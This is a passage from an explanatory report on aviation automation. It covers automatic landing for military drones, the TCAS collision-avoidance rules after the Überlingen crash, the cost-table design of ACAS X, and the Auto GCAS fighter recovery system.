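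The investigators also blamed the equipment. The pilot had no display of height above the ground and few sounds to go by, and the Air Force had put the Reaper into service without a simulator suitable for practising landings. The Air Force has since fitted three laser altimeters, which show height below 100 feet, and given every operational squadron a certified simulator. Some of the danger in landing by hand came from missing instruments and training, which the Air Force could supply without automating landings.

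Lack of practice is a particular problem because mission crews normally leave landings to a crew at the airfield. In April 2010 a student crew with mission experience was learning to land a Predator in California. During a touch-and-go, a landing followed at once by another take-off, the aircraft suddenly lost lift at low speed, and gusts probably made the loss worse, according to the U.S. Air Force report on the accident. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the student pilot had not noticed the speed was too low and that the Predator broke up, at a cost of about $3.7 million.

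### What an automatic landing system does

The Army's Shadow, a surveillance drone weighing about 330 pounds, landed using the Tactical Automatic Landing System. A radar antenna on the ground tracks a transponder on the aircraft and measures its direction and angle above the ground. A computer compares this position with the glide slope, the path down to the touchdown point, and sends speed, pitch and roll commands to keep the aircraft on it. If a gust pushes the Shadow outside set limits, the computer breaks off the approach and flies the aircraft around for another attempt.

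A fixed limit matters because people often press on. *Birds of Prey* (Nullmeyer, Herz and colleagues, 2007) studied the Predator's 30 Class A mishaps up to September 2006 and found that pilots often continued a marginal landing when they should have gone around.

The automatic system also needs no picture of the runway. The Shadow's ground crew cannot see the aircraft as it lands, either directly or through a camera, and rely on an observer outside to tell them that it is down so that they can stop the engine. Russ Walker, a vice-president at the manufacturer AAI, told Route Fifty in 2009 that the system had flown more than 100,000 missions and that he remembered very few landing incidents it had caused. Williams's earlier count for the FAA is less flattering:

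| | Hunter | Shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Who lands it | A person beside the runway | A computer |
| Accidents examined | 32 | 24 |
| Accidents involving human factors | 15 (47%) | 5 (21%) |
| Landing errors by an external pilot | 7 (22%) | None |
| Failures of the automatic landing system | None fitted | 6 (25%) |

Automation removed the external pilot's errors, but failures of the landing system made up about as large a share of the Shadow's accidents. These shares don't show whether the computer landed better than a person, because they also depend on how often each aircraft crashed for other reasons. Comparing the risks would require the number of landings, which Williams does not give. The Shadow was also new, and his data stop in April 2004.

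One failure of the landing system led to a second crash. After a Shadow was damaged on landing, its crew sent a command to stop the engine, but the broken antenna never received it. The crew then took control of another Shadow that was approaching to land. The ground station was still transmitting the command, so the second aircraft's engine stopped and the aircraft crashed. The crew had skipped steps on the handover checklist, and no display clearly showed that the command was still active.

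Automation can also cause an accident while working as designed. Williams (2006), in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, describes the loss of a Fire Scout, the Navy's uncrewed helicopter, after ground handlers damaged its antennas. The helicopter was hovering at 500 feet, but its altimeter read two feet. When commanded to land, it descended two feet and its control system shut down the engine, as it would after a normal touchdown. Anyone watching could see that the helicopter was still in the air, a decisive fact like the broken leg in Meehl's example, but the shutdown was automatic.

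### Young's criticism and the correction

Stars and Stripes, the US military newspaper, reported Young's complaint that the Air Force had lost a third of all the Predators it had bought and had not budgeted for automatic landing. A defence official told the paper that human error caused 36% of the 65 mishaps and that "roughly half of those" happened at landing. Young had ordered the Air Force to adopt automatic landing as fast as possible. He expected automatic landing and better ground stations together to reduce Predator losses by 25%.

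His spokesman then sent reporters corrected figures, which Christian published in *No Robot in the Loop Here!*. The Air Force had bought 195 Predators since 1994 and lost 65 in Class A mishaps. Human error still accounted for 36% of the losses, but landings accounted for about 15% of all losses, instead of the earlier figure of half of the losses due to human error.

| | First report | Correction |
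|---|---|---|
| Predators lost | 65 | 65 |
| Lost through human error | About 23 | About 23 |
| Lost at landing | About 12 (half of 23) | About 10 (15% of 65) |
| Landing losses as a share of all losses | 18% | 15% |

On a careful reading, the first report overstated the landing losses by only about two aircraft. But a reader could easily take "half of those" to mean half of all 65, or about 32, and some of the coverage went further. Defense Daily wrote that the lack of automatic landing had contributed to losing a third of the fleet "to crash landings". The same article quotes Young's much lower estimate that automatic landing could have prevented "probably a sixth" of the losses, or about 11 aircraft. The correction fits Young's estimate well and rules out the higher figures.

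Automatic landing could have saved at most about ten Predators. The correction gives the phase of flight in which the aircraft were lost, not the cause, so some of the ten may have had a mechanical failure that no landing system could have overcome. If automatic landing had saved all ten and caused no crashes of its own, the Air Force would have lost 55 Predators instead of 65. At Young's price of $3 million to $4 million each, that would have saved $30 million to $40 million over 15 years, before the cost of the equipment. His 25% reduction would have meant about 16 fewer losses, so the better ground stations would have had to prevent at least six.

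Nullmeyer and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of the Predator's Class A mishaps started en route, where the aircraft spends most of its time. All the Class A landing mishaps occurred in the three years to September 2006, when the number of crews more than doubled and new pilots had less experience. Inexperience is therefore a plausible part of the cause, and better training might help. The Air Force revised its crew training at the end of 2006. *Training Interventions to Reduce Air Force Predator Mishaps* (Nullmeyer and Montijo, 2009) reports that mishaps due to operator error fell over the next two years, although total mishaps rose. This decline does not prove that the training worked, but Young's total since 1994 does not show it.

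### Why the Army was a poor comparison

Young said the Army had lost only "an insignificant fraction" of its drones. *Air & Space Forces Magazine* noted that his spokesman had no Army data to compare with the Air Force's. Manning, Rash and colleagues (2004) also report in *The Role of Human Causal Factors in U.S. Army Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Accidents* that the Army had long recorded drone accidents as ground accidents, and they warn that its database may be incomplete.

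The services' aircraft, crews and missions also differed. A Predator weighs nearly seven times as much as a Shadow, and the Shadow stops by catching a cable. The Air Force used qualified pilots, mostly in the United States, to fly missions across a theatre of war. The Army used enlisted operators close to the ground units they supported (Buchanan, 2010, *Joint Doctrine for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*). Any of these differences could cause a difference in losses between the services, so comparing those losses cannot measure the effect of automatic landing.

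The Hunter and the Shadow belonged to the same service, but they were very different aircraft. A fair test would compare accidents per thousand landings for one type of drone landed by hand and by computer, at the same airfields and in similar weather.

### Automatic landing reaches the Reaper

The Air Force's supporters attributed the delay to the demand for surveillance over Iraq and Afghanistan. The Pentagon had told the service to provide as much as possible, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The service was keeping up 35 simultaneous Predator and Reaper patrols and working towards 50 by 2011, two years before the Army's version of the Predator was due to be ready. Christian suspected an attachment to the tradition of piloting, though he hoped there was a better reason. Both the demand for patrols and this attachment may have played a part. Malenic's *Air Force Defends Against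 Criticism On Drone Losses* reported that an Air Force officer replied to Young within weeks, saying the service would eventually fit automatic landing to its large drones.

An Air Force Reaper first landed itself on 7 August 2018 (ASDNews, *USAF Completes 1st Auto-Land Using MQ-9 Block 5*, 2018). Developers finished testing the automatic landing system in October 2020. The tests included landings in heavy crosswinds and with the control link lost (Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, *MQ-9 Program Office completes ATLC testing*). An attack squadron in the main Reaper wing first used the system on 3 August 2021 (Bernard, *489th ATKS utilizes new MQ-9 Capability*, 2021).

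The Reaper's landing system uses sensors on the aircraft instead of a ground radar. The autopilot makes the quick corrections on board, so the delay in the satellite link matters much less and a distant crew can supervise the landing. The Air Force values this mainly because it can send fewer people abroad. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* reported in 2023 that a deployment that once needed about 55 maintainers now needed ten. A human crew still monitors each landing. All student crews were qualifying on the system in a simulator and would likely get live practice later at their squadrons, so Bainbridge's warning about monitors who lack manual practice applies to them.

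The published accident rates don't show whether landings became safer, because they combine all phases of flight. The overall rate did not improve at first. Air Force Times reported that in fiscal 2023 it was the highest for Air Force drones since 2016, and that accidents destroyed six Reapers. Some of those aircraft may have been lost far from a runway, and crews may still have been landing many others by hand.

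### The Gray Eagle's accident record

The Gray Eagle, the Army's version of the Predator, takes off and lands automatically. Its Class A mishap rate averaged 6.03 per 100,000 hours over the five years to fiscal 2024, according to the U.S. Army Combat Readiness Center's *FY24 Aviation Annual Assessment* (2025). The hand-landed Predator's lifetime rate was 6.4. The two aircraft flew in different years and on different missions, so the similarity does not show that automatic landing had no effect. Eliminating the 15% of Predator losses that happened at landing would have lowered its rate only to about 5.4, and differences in engines or weather could easily hide a change that small.

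The Gray Eagle's rate for fiscal 2024 was much lower, at 1.55 mishaps per 100,000 hours, but this was based on a single mishap in 64,516 hours, so the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.04 to 8.6. One mishap early in fiscal 2025 put that year's rate at 10.19 by 19 December.

Few of its earlier crashes look like landing accidents. C4ISRNET's *These two drones are leaders in accident rates* (2018) reviewed 35 Class A mishaps and attributed at least 11 to engine problems and seven to lost links. Three aircraft hit mountains and two ran out of fuel in a holding pattern.

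People also kept making mistakes. Koch (2021), in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety*, writes that human error accounted for an average of 41% of the Gray Eagle's Class A to C mishaps over five years. In Young's figures, which cover only Class A, it accounted for 36% of Predator losses. Koch's examples from Army drones are mostly setup errors. One crew did not load the terrain data into the control station, and the aircraft flew into the ground. Another entered the wrong instructions for a lost link, and the aircraft came down when it ran out of fuel.

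## Collision warnings that pilots must obey: the Überlingen crash and after

Large airliners carry a device that tracks nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks likely, displays an instruction to climb or descend. The pilots still fly the aircraft, but they must follow the instruction even when an air traffic controller has just ordered the opposite. This rule became clear only after two aircraft collided over southern Germany in 2002, killing 71 people.

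### How the device works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) first flew on commercial aircraft in 1990. It follows fixed rules that engineers wrote, so it is not AI in the sense used here. According to Kuchar and Drumm's *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007), TCAS sends a radio query to nearby aircraft once a second. Their transponders, the radio units that also answer controllers' radar, reply with each aircraft's altitude. TCAS calculates each aircraft's distance from how long its reply takes to arrive, and tracks how fast that distance is shrinking.

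Dividing the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed gives the approximate time until they are closest. Two jets 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots are about 40 seconds from their closest point. A threshold set in seconds, unlike one set in miles, gives the crew the same amount of warning whether the other aircraft is fast or slow.

The first warning is a traffic advisory, a voice saying "traffic, traffic". It comes 20 to 48 seconds before the predicted collision, with longer times at higher altitudes. The crew should look for the other aircraft but, according to the FAA, must not manoeuvre yet. If the danger remains, a resolution advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision. This is an instruction such as "climb, climb", with a display of the vertical speed to fly.

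To choose the direction, TCAS predicts the result of a climb and of a descent. Both predictions assume that the pilot takes five seconds to react and then accelerates at a quarter of the force of gravity until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute, while the other aircraft carries on as before. TCAS picks the direction that leaves more height between the aircraft, and then the gentlest manoeuvre that achieves a set minimum vertical separation. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units compare their choices over a data link. If both choose to climb, the unit with the lower identification number keeps its choice and the other switches to a descent. TCAS never advises a turn, because it cannot measure the direction of the other aircraft precisely enough.

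TCAS does not account for controllers' instructions or storms, and it cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), from the European air traffic organisation, gives the example of a 2006 collision over Brazil. A business jet's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing, so the TCAS on an approaching Boeing 737 gave no warning, and all 154 people on the 737 died.

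### The last fifty seconds at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. They were approaching each other at right angles near Überlingen, on Lake Constance, both at 36,000 feet. A single controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft, because the air traffic company had for years let one controller work alone on quiet nights while the other rested.

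Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the crash from the flight recorders and from radar and radio recordings (*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004). Times are in Coordinated Universal Time.

| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend to 35,000 feet | |
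| 21:34:56 | Pilot begins to descend; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend" |
| 21:34:58 | | Crew switches off the autopilot and begins to descend |
| 21:34:59 | Copilot points out the climb advisory; captain replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 21:35:02 | Pilot pulls back, and the descent stops getting faster | |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction and the crew acknowledges it | |
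| 21:35:05 | Pilot pushes forward again, and the descent passes 2,000 feet per minute | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew tells Zurich it is making a TCAS descent |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "increase climb"; copilot points it out again | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The copilot who twice pointed out the climb advisory was a spare pilot with no duties on this flight. The captain was an instructor supervising the pilot at the controls. That pilot seems to have hesitated between the two instructions for a few seconds, until the controller repeated his instruction.

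The controller had noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart. He also told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was coming from their left. Neither crew had reported an advisory to him when he gave his instructions, and the Boeing crew reported theirs only 13 seconds before the collision.

The Tupolev crew saw the Boeing almost a minute before the impact, but seeing it did not help them choose the right manoeuvre. As the Tupolev descended, its navigator said that the Boeing would pass beneath them, which was a reason to climb.

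### Why TCAS did not reverse its advice

TCAS can reverse an advisory if the situation gets worse. If it had done so at Überlingen, the Tupolev crew, who were already descending, would have been instructed to descend, and the Boeing crew would presumably have obeyed a new instruction to climb. Kuchar and Drumm explain why TCAS did not reverse the advisories.

The version of TCAS then in use reversed its advice only if the aircraft with the lower identification number requested the reversal, the current advisory looked inadequate, the reversed one looked adequate, and the two aircraft were at least 100 feet apart in height. The Tupolev had the lower number. Its TCAS calculated as if the crew were climbing as advised, so until the last few seconds it predicted a safe distance. Even if the Boeing had had the lower number, TCAS would probably not have reversed its advice, because the two aircraft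 descended together and stayed within 100 feet of each other in height.

Much the same had happened in Japan 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001 a controller confused two Japan Airlines flights and told the wrong one, a Boeing 747, to descend. Its crew did so although TCAS advised a climb. The crew of the other aircraft, a DC-10, also descended, as TCAS advised. The 747's pilot avoided a collision with a last-moment dive that injured about 100 people on board.

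Researchers who monitored European airspace after Überlingen identified ten events, including the crash itself, in which one aircraft flew against its advisory, TCAS did not reverse the advisories, and the aircraft collided or nearly did. EUROCONTROL used the flight hours the researchers had examined to estimate that such events happened more than fifty times a year in Europe and would cause a collision about every four years.

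EUROCONTROL therefore proposed that TCAS check whether an aircraft is moving as advised, and that designers drop the 100-foot condition. In simulated encounters where one crew did not follow its advisory, the change increased separation in 92% of the cases it affected. Version 7.1 included an improved reversal rule and clearer wording. According to the FAA, "level off, level off" replaced "adjust vertical speed, adjust", to which some pilots had responded by moving the wrong way. Europe has required version 7.1 since December 2015.

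### The duty to obey and its exceptions

The Tupolev crew broke no clear and universal rule. The BFU listed their descent against the advisory as an immediate cause of the crash, but it also found the TCAS regulations "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". The finding covered the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation body, and the national rules and company manuals derived from them. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that regulators and equipment makers had interpreted ICAO's ambiguous text differently.

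After the crash, ICAO changed its procedures to state that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss aviation office FOCA, repeats this rule and requires pilots to comply immediately. Guidance from the airline association IATA adds that the crew must immediately tell the controller about any advisory that takes them away from their clearance, and return to their assigned altitude when TCAS announces that the conflict is over.

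Pilots may refuse an advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft. For example, warnings of a stall, wind shear (a sudden change in wind) or high ground ahead take precedence. Designers have built part of this order into TCAS, which gives no resolution advisories close to the ground and withdraws any current one when a terrain warning sounds.

Pilots must follow an advisory even when they doubt it. EUROCONTROL accepts that some advisories are false or unnecessary, but says that pilots cannot identify these in the seconds available and should follow every one. The justification is the same as for the engine fire alarm in the first section. Obeying a false advisory usually changes the aircraft's altitude by only a few hundred feet, whereas ignoring a true one may kill everyone on board.

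Giving terrain warnings precedence has created a new weakness. Someone on the ground can set off a false terrain warning in an aircraft cruising far above any mountain by jamming or faking satellite navigation signals. EUROCONTROL notes that the aircraft then gets no resolution advisories until ten seconds after the warning ends.

### Why partial obedience can be worse than none

At Überlingen, TCAS sounded its advisories 36 seconds before the collision. A crew that responded as TCAS assumes would have climbed or descended by about 740 feet in that time. The Tupolev actually descended 1,110 feet. These figures give the approximate height between the aircraft if the crews had acted differently:

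| Tupolev | Boeing | Height between them |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs on TCAS advice | Descends on TCAS advice | 1,470 feet |
| Stays level | Descends on TCAS advice | 740 feet |
| Descends on the controller's instruction | Stays level | 1,110 feet |
| Descends on the controller's instruction | Descends on TCAS advice | None |

The aircraft would have avoided each other if both crews had followed TCAS, or if both had ignored it and relied on the controller. They collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the Boeing crew followed TCAS. The general rule for disagreements between a person and a machine considers one decision at a time, but here a second crew was acting on the same machine's advice. When the Tupolev crew overrode TCAS, they made the Boeing crew's correct response dangerous.

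Any shared rule would have prevented this, including one that put the controller first. But there are good reasons to put TCAS first. It gives advice only when the controller's normal separation has already failed. It updates its measurements every second and sends matching instructions to both cockpits almost at once, while the Zurich controller needed nearly eight seconds to speak one instruction to one crew.

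Engineers measure the benefit of TCAS by its risk ratio. This is the probability of a near collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it, where a near collision means passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Kuchar and Drumm simulated encounters typical of Europe, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) reports results for version 7.1 in a model of US airspace:

| Simulated airspace | Both crews follow their advisories | One crew does not respond |
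|---|---|---|
| Europe | 2% | 23% |
| United States | 1.59% | 9.61% |

If both crews comply, TCAS removes about 98% of the risk. If one crew does nothing, the remaining risk is six times as high in the US model and more than ten times as high in the European one, but still far below the risk without TCAS. The two models contain different mixes of encounters, so the 23% and 9.61% figures can't be used to compare the safety of American and European pilots.

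A crew that manoeuvres against its advisory does more harm than one that does nothing, because it reduces the separation that the other crew is creating. Kuchar and Drumm give no separate ratio for this case.

### How often pilots follow the advisories

Most pilots do not respond exactly as TCAS assumes. Kuchar and Drumm report that around Boston between June 2005 and January 2006, only 13% of responses to climb advisories were fast and strong enough. Another 63% were in the right direction but too slow or too weak, and 24% were in the wrong direction. Controllers there often let pilots keep their own distance from traffic they could see, which probably explains some of the wrong-way responses.

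A larger European study better represents airline flying. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) assessed 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, drawn from a year of radar data covering more than nine million flight hours. They judged each response by two methods. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed the advisory required. Method B also allows for a five-second pilot reaction time and a limited rate of acceleration.

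The difference between Method A and Method B matters when an advisory reverses an aircraft's vertical direction. If the aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet per minute when the pilot hears "climb", a pilot who responds perfectly will be climbing at only about 450 feet per minute after eight seconds. Method A counts this as a failure and Method B counts it as a success.

| Correct responses | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
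|---|---|---|
| Method A | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Method B | 55.0% | 53.7% |

Pilots followed a little over half of the advisories correctly once they had time to respond. Most of the other responses were too weak. Under Method B, 31.4% of pilots were moving the right way after eight seconds but not fast enough. For instructions to climb or descend, no more than 33% of responses were correct under either method, and about 5% were in the wrong direction under Method B. Airline crews did better than cargo, business and military crews.

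Pilots report fewer failures than the radar data show. In the *TCAS RA Survey*, EUROCONTROL and IATA asked 3,800 pilots from 95 countries about the five years to 2017. About 36% had received a resolution advisory, and about 15% of those pilots had been involved in at least one that the crew did not follow as instructed. Pilots may not notice or remember responding too weakly, which would explain much of the gap.

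When pilots did not follow a collision warning, the most common reason was that they could see the other aircraft, which accounted for 45% of cases in EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed*. The pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft or misjudge its path, and cannot see what the other crew is about to do, even if the sighting seems like Meehl's broken leg, a decisive fact that the machine lacks. FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation also lists reluctance to depart from a controller's clearance and fear of an official inquiry as reasons.

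Lack of practice probably contributes too. The European radar data contain about one advisory per 7,000 flight hours, so an airline pilot might go years without one. EUROCONTROL recommends regular simulator training in which the advisory comes as a surprise.

EUROCONTROL analysed 90 cases in which aircraft came too close en route and placed seven in the most serious class. In two of those seven, a crew had not followed an advisory, and only luck prevented a collision.

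### Autopilots that fly the advisory

Crews have traditionally switched off the autopilot and flown the advisory by hand. Airbus now offers an autopilot that can fly it, as *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes. If the autopilot is on when the advisory comes, it moves the aircraft to the required vertical speed while the pilots monitor it, and they can still disconnect it. The machine then flies the manoeuvre as well as commanding it, which should remove the slow and weak responses that make up most of the failures.

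A second Airbus function is designed to prevent unnecessary advisories. An aircraft climbing quickly towards its assigned altitude can trigger one in another aircraft 1,000 feet above, because TCAS does not take into account that the first aircraft is about to level off. The function slows the climb earlier.

There is little evidence yet of how much these functions help. Michalski and Drozdowski found no clear difference in compliance between Airbus and Boeing aircraft, but they did not separate aircraft with an automatic response from those without one.

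### ACAS X: advice from a computed table

Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) write in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that the rules of TCAS are hard to modify and that the system cannot easily use new sources of data. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, began as a research project at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) introduced it in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. ACAS X looks up the best advisory in a large table instead of choosing one with hand-written rules.

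A computer calculates the table in advance. Engineers first build a probabilistic model of how two aircraft may move from one second to the next, including the chance that a pilot responds late or the other aircraft turns out to be climbing. They then assign a cost to each bad outcome, with a very high cost for a near collision and small ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. For each situation *s* and each possible advisory *a* (including none), the computer finds the expected total cost:

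*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × min *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

*C* is the immediate cost, *P* is the probability that situation *s′* follows, and the last term is the cost of the best choice *a′* in that new situation. The computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach, a method called dynamic programming. In flight, ACAS X uses its sensors to estimate how likely each situation is, weights the table entries by those probabilities, and chooses the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

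Suppose ACAS X assigns a penalty of 1 to a near collision and 0.01 to an advisory. If an advisory now would leave a 0.1% chance of a near collision, its expected penalty is 0.011. If waiting another second has an expected penalty of 0.004, counting any advisory needed later, ACAS X waits. It issues the advisory once waiting has the higher expected penalty. The designers therefore have to state openly how many unnecessary alarms they would accept to prevent one near collision.

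ACAS X does not learn from experience in flight, and engineers can inspect its table before anyone uses it. The quality of its advice depends on whether the model's probabilities and the penalties its designers chose are right.

ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, did better than TCAS in European simulations. EUROCONTROL reports that when pilots follow the advisories, the risk ratio is 3.7% to 4.2% with ACAS Xa and 4.9% with TCAS. When one pilot does not follow them, ACAS Xa improves safety by about 47%. Over 12 million simulated flight hours, it also cut the number of resolution advisories from 1,624 to 638. This reduction may matter as much if fewer false alarms make pilots more willing to obey.

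TCAS was more effective than ACAS Xa between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system, though the difference was small compared with ACAS Xa's overall gain. Europe approved ACAS Xa for use in March 2025.

### Collision avoidance without a pilot on board

Remotely piloted aircraft have particular trouble with TCAS because its calculations allow the pilot only five seconds to react. Kuchar and Drumm found in simulations of the Global Hawk that the risk of collision rose sharply once the total delay exceeded 10 to 15 seconds, especially at low altitude. With longer delays, TCAS could make a collision more likely than it would be without the system, because the aircraft might still be following an old instruction after the situation had changed. The satellite link accounts for only a second or so of the delay.

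ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, can respond to its own advisories automatically. It can also advise turns, alone or combined with a climb or descent, because it uses more precise position data that other aircraft broadcast. It coordinates its manoeuvres with aircraft that carry TCAS or ACAS Xa. Its technical standard was complete by April 2025, but the system did not yet have approval for European airspace.

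## Systems that take control without asking: Auto GCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

While a pilot is flying by hand, two other systems can move the aircraft's controls without a command. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls F-16 fighters out of dives, and its manufacturer credits it with saving 13 pilots. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, and 346 people died in the crashes. Like TCAS, both systems follow fixed rules and are not AI.

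### How Auto GCAS pulls an aircraft up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. A hard turn can drain blood from the brain until the pilot faints, and a pilot in cloud or darkness can lose track of which way is up. The US Air Force had 34 such F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths (Fabara, 2012, *Keeping the warfighter safe*). Lockheed Martin, which helped develop Auto GCAS, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to these crashes on its *Auto GCAS* page.

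Earlier systems only warned the pilot. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) gives three reasons why that was not enough: warnings are prone to false alarms, a disoriented pilot may respond with the wrong manoeuvre, and an unconscious pilot cannot respond at all.

Auto GCAS continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path touches the ground, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity (5 g). The pilot regains control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain. The pilot can end the recovery at any moment and can switch the system off before or during a flight.

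In 2016 a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard fainted in a high-speed turn, and his F-16 dived from about 17,000 feet. His instructor correctly called for him to pull up, but the student was unconscious and could not respond. Fighter Sweep, a website about military flying, reports that Auto GCAS began the recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled up as well.

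### Why it acts so late

The engineers ranked three requirements in order of priority: to do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, not to impede the pilot's mission, and to avoid collisions. Putting collision avoidance last makes sense because a pilot whom Auto GCAS fails to save is no worse off than one without it, whereas a needless pull-up could spoil an attack or cause an accident. Fighter pilots also dive at the ground on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

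A fixed minimum height would have interrupted them constantly. If an aircraft at constant speed *v* pulls *n* times the force of gravity to recover from a dive at angle *γ* below the horizon, the height it loses is:

*h* = (*v*²/*g*) × ln[(*n* − cos *γ*)/(*n* − 1)]

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and ln is the natural logarithm. A 5 g pull out of a 60-degree dive takes about 4,400 feet at 652 knots but about 1,100 feet at half that speed. A system that always pulled up at 4,400 feet would save the fast aircraft but take control of the slow one 3,300 feet higher than necessary. In practice, both need somewhat more height because rolling upright takes time.

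The engineers therefore measured the margin in seconds. Test pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety. The ratings showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Lyons and colleagues use the term "nuisance budget" for the time between the pilot's comfort limit and the last moment when a full-strength recovery would clear the ground. A recovery that starts in that time is late enough not to annoy the pilot and early enough to work. Flynn, a test pilot, told Aviation Today (2018) that extensive testing had led to a figure of 1.5 seconds.

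Waiting this long also makes the pilot's inaction stronger evidence of incapacitation, because an alert pilot would nearly always have pulled up already. Suppose that the pilot is incapacitated in one steep dive in 1,000, and that an alert pilot leaves the pull-up this late in one dive in 10,000. A system that acted at the start of every dive would interrupt an alert pilot in 99.9% of its activations, compared with about 9% for one that waited until the last moment. These numbers are invented, but they show how a system can keep false alarms rare even when the danger is rare.

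Acting late leaves little room for error, so the recovery has to work. According to Air Combat Command, tests that ended in 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights, with no failures. The true failure rate is therefore probably below about 0.2%, at least in similar conditions.

### How many pilots it has saved

The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in September 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since then (*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, undated). Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The head of the company's Israeli branch repeated the higher figures in December 2026, when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026).

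A "save" is a judgement about what would have happened without the system. Some of these pilots might have recovered in the last second, though the system activates so late that this is unlikely for most. The total is also close to what the Air Force expected. In 2012, Fabara reported a forecast of 14 aircraft and 10 people saved over the remaining life of the F-16.

AFRL also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of crashes of this kind. Lyons and colleagues describe this as a design figure based on past accidents, not a measured result. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* reports no deaths from such crashes in the F-16 since the system was installed. That can be true only of aircraft that carried it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in November and December 2014 after becoming disoriented, when the Air Force had only just started installing the system.

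The F-35 fighter has had Auto GCAS since 2019, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers. Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today in 2018 that they had no near-term plans to put it in airliners.

### How pilots came to trust it

Pilots fiercely resisted Auto GCAS during its three decades of development, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation to air safety investigators. Their distrust mattered because a pilot could turn the system off.

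Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California, for 20 to 60 minutes each. The pilots' biggest reason for trusting Auto GCAS was that it did not raise false alarms. They also trusted it because they had seen it work reliably in tests and because it recovers with the same wings-level pull they had learned to fly themselves. Two arrows on the display in front of the pilot move toward each other as a recovery approaches, so the pull-up does not surprise the pilot.

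The arrows might also encourage too much trust. Pilots could use them to judge how close to the ground they can fly, and so take new risks. Lyons and colleagues raise this possibility but do not report that any pilot did so. Their sample was small, and test pilots who had worked with the system for years may be easier to convince than pilots in an ordinary squadron.

In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed pilots in operational F-16 units during the first year of a longer study and found that they generally received the system well, although some factors lowered their trust. Researchers also surveyed 142 operational pilots online. Only about 12% had experienced an activation, so the rest had to base their opinion on training, an understanding of how the system works, and other pilots' accounts.

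Those accounts soon included rescues. The first credited save was over Syria, and Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* notes the good publicity it brought. In AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer on the project, contrasted the early resistance with pilots' attitudes just weeks after the system was introduced. Fighter Sweep interviewed current and former F-16 pilots and found none who disliked it. None of these sources compares the same pilots' attitudes before and after the first save, so they cannot separate the effect of the rescues from the effect of flying with a system that rarely interfered.

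### What MCAS did and why

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s. *Case Study Lion Air 610* (Albright, 2019) reports that these engines would have made the aircraft unstable in some rare conditions. Boeing added MCAS to correct this without applying for a new type certificate or requiring more pilot training.

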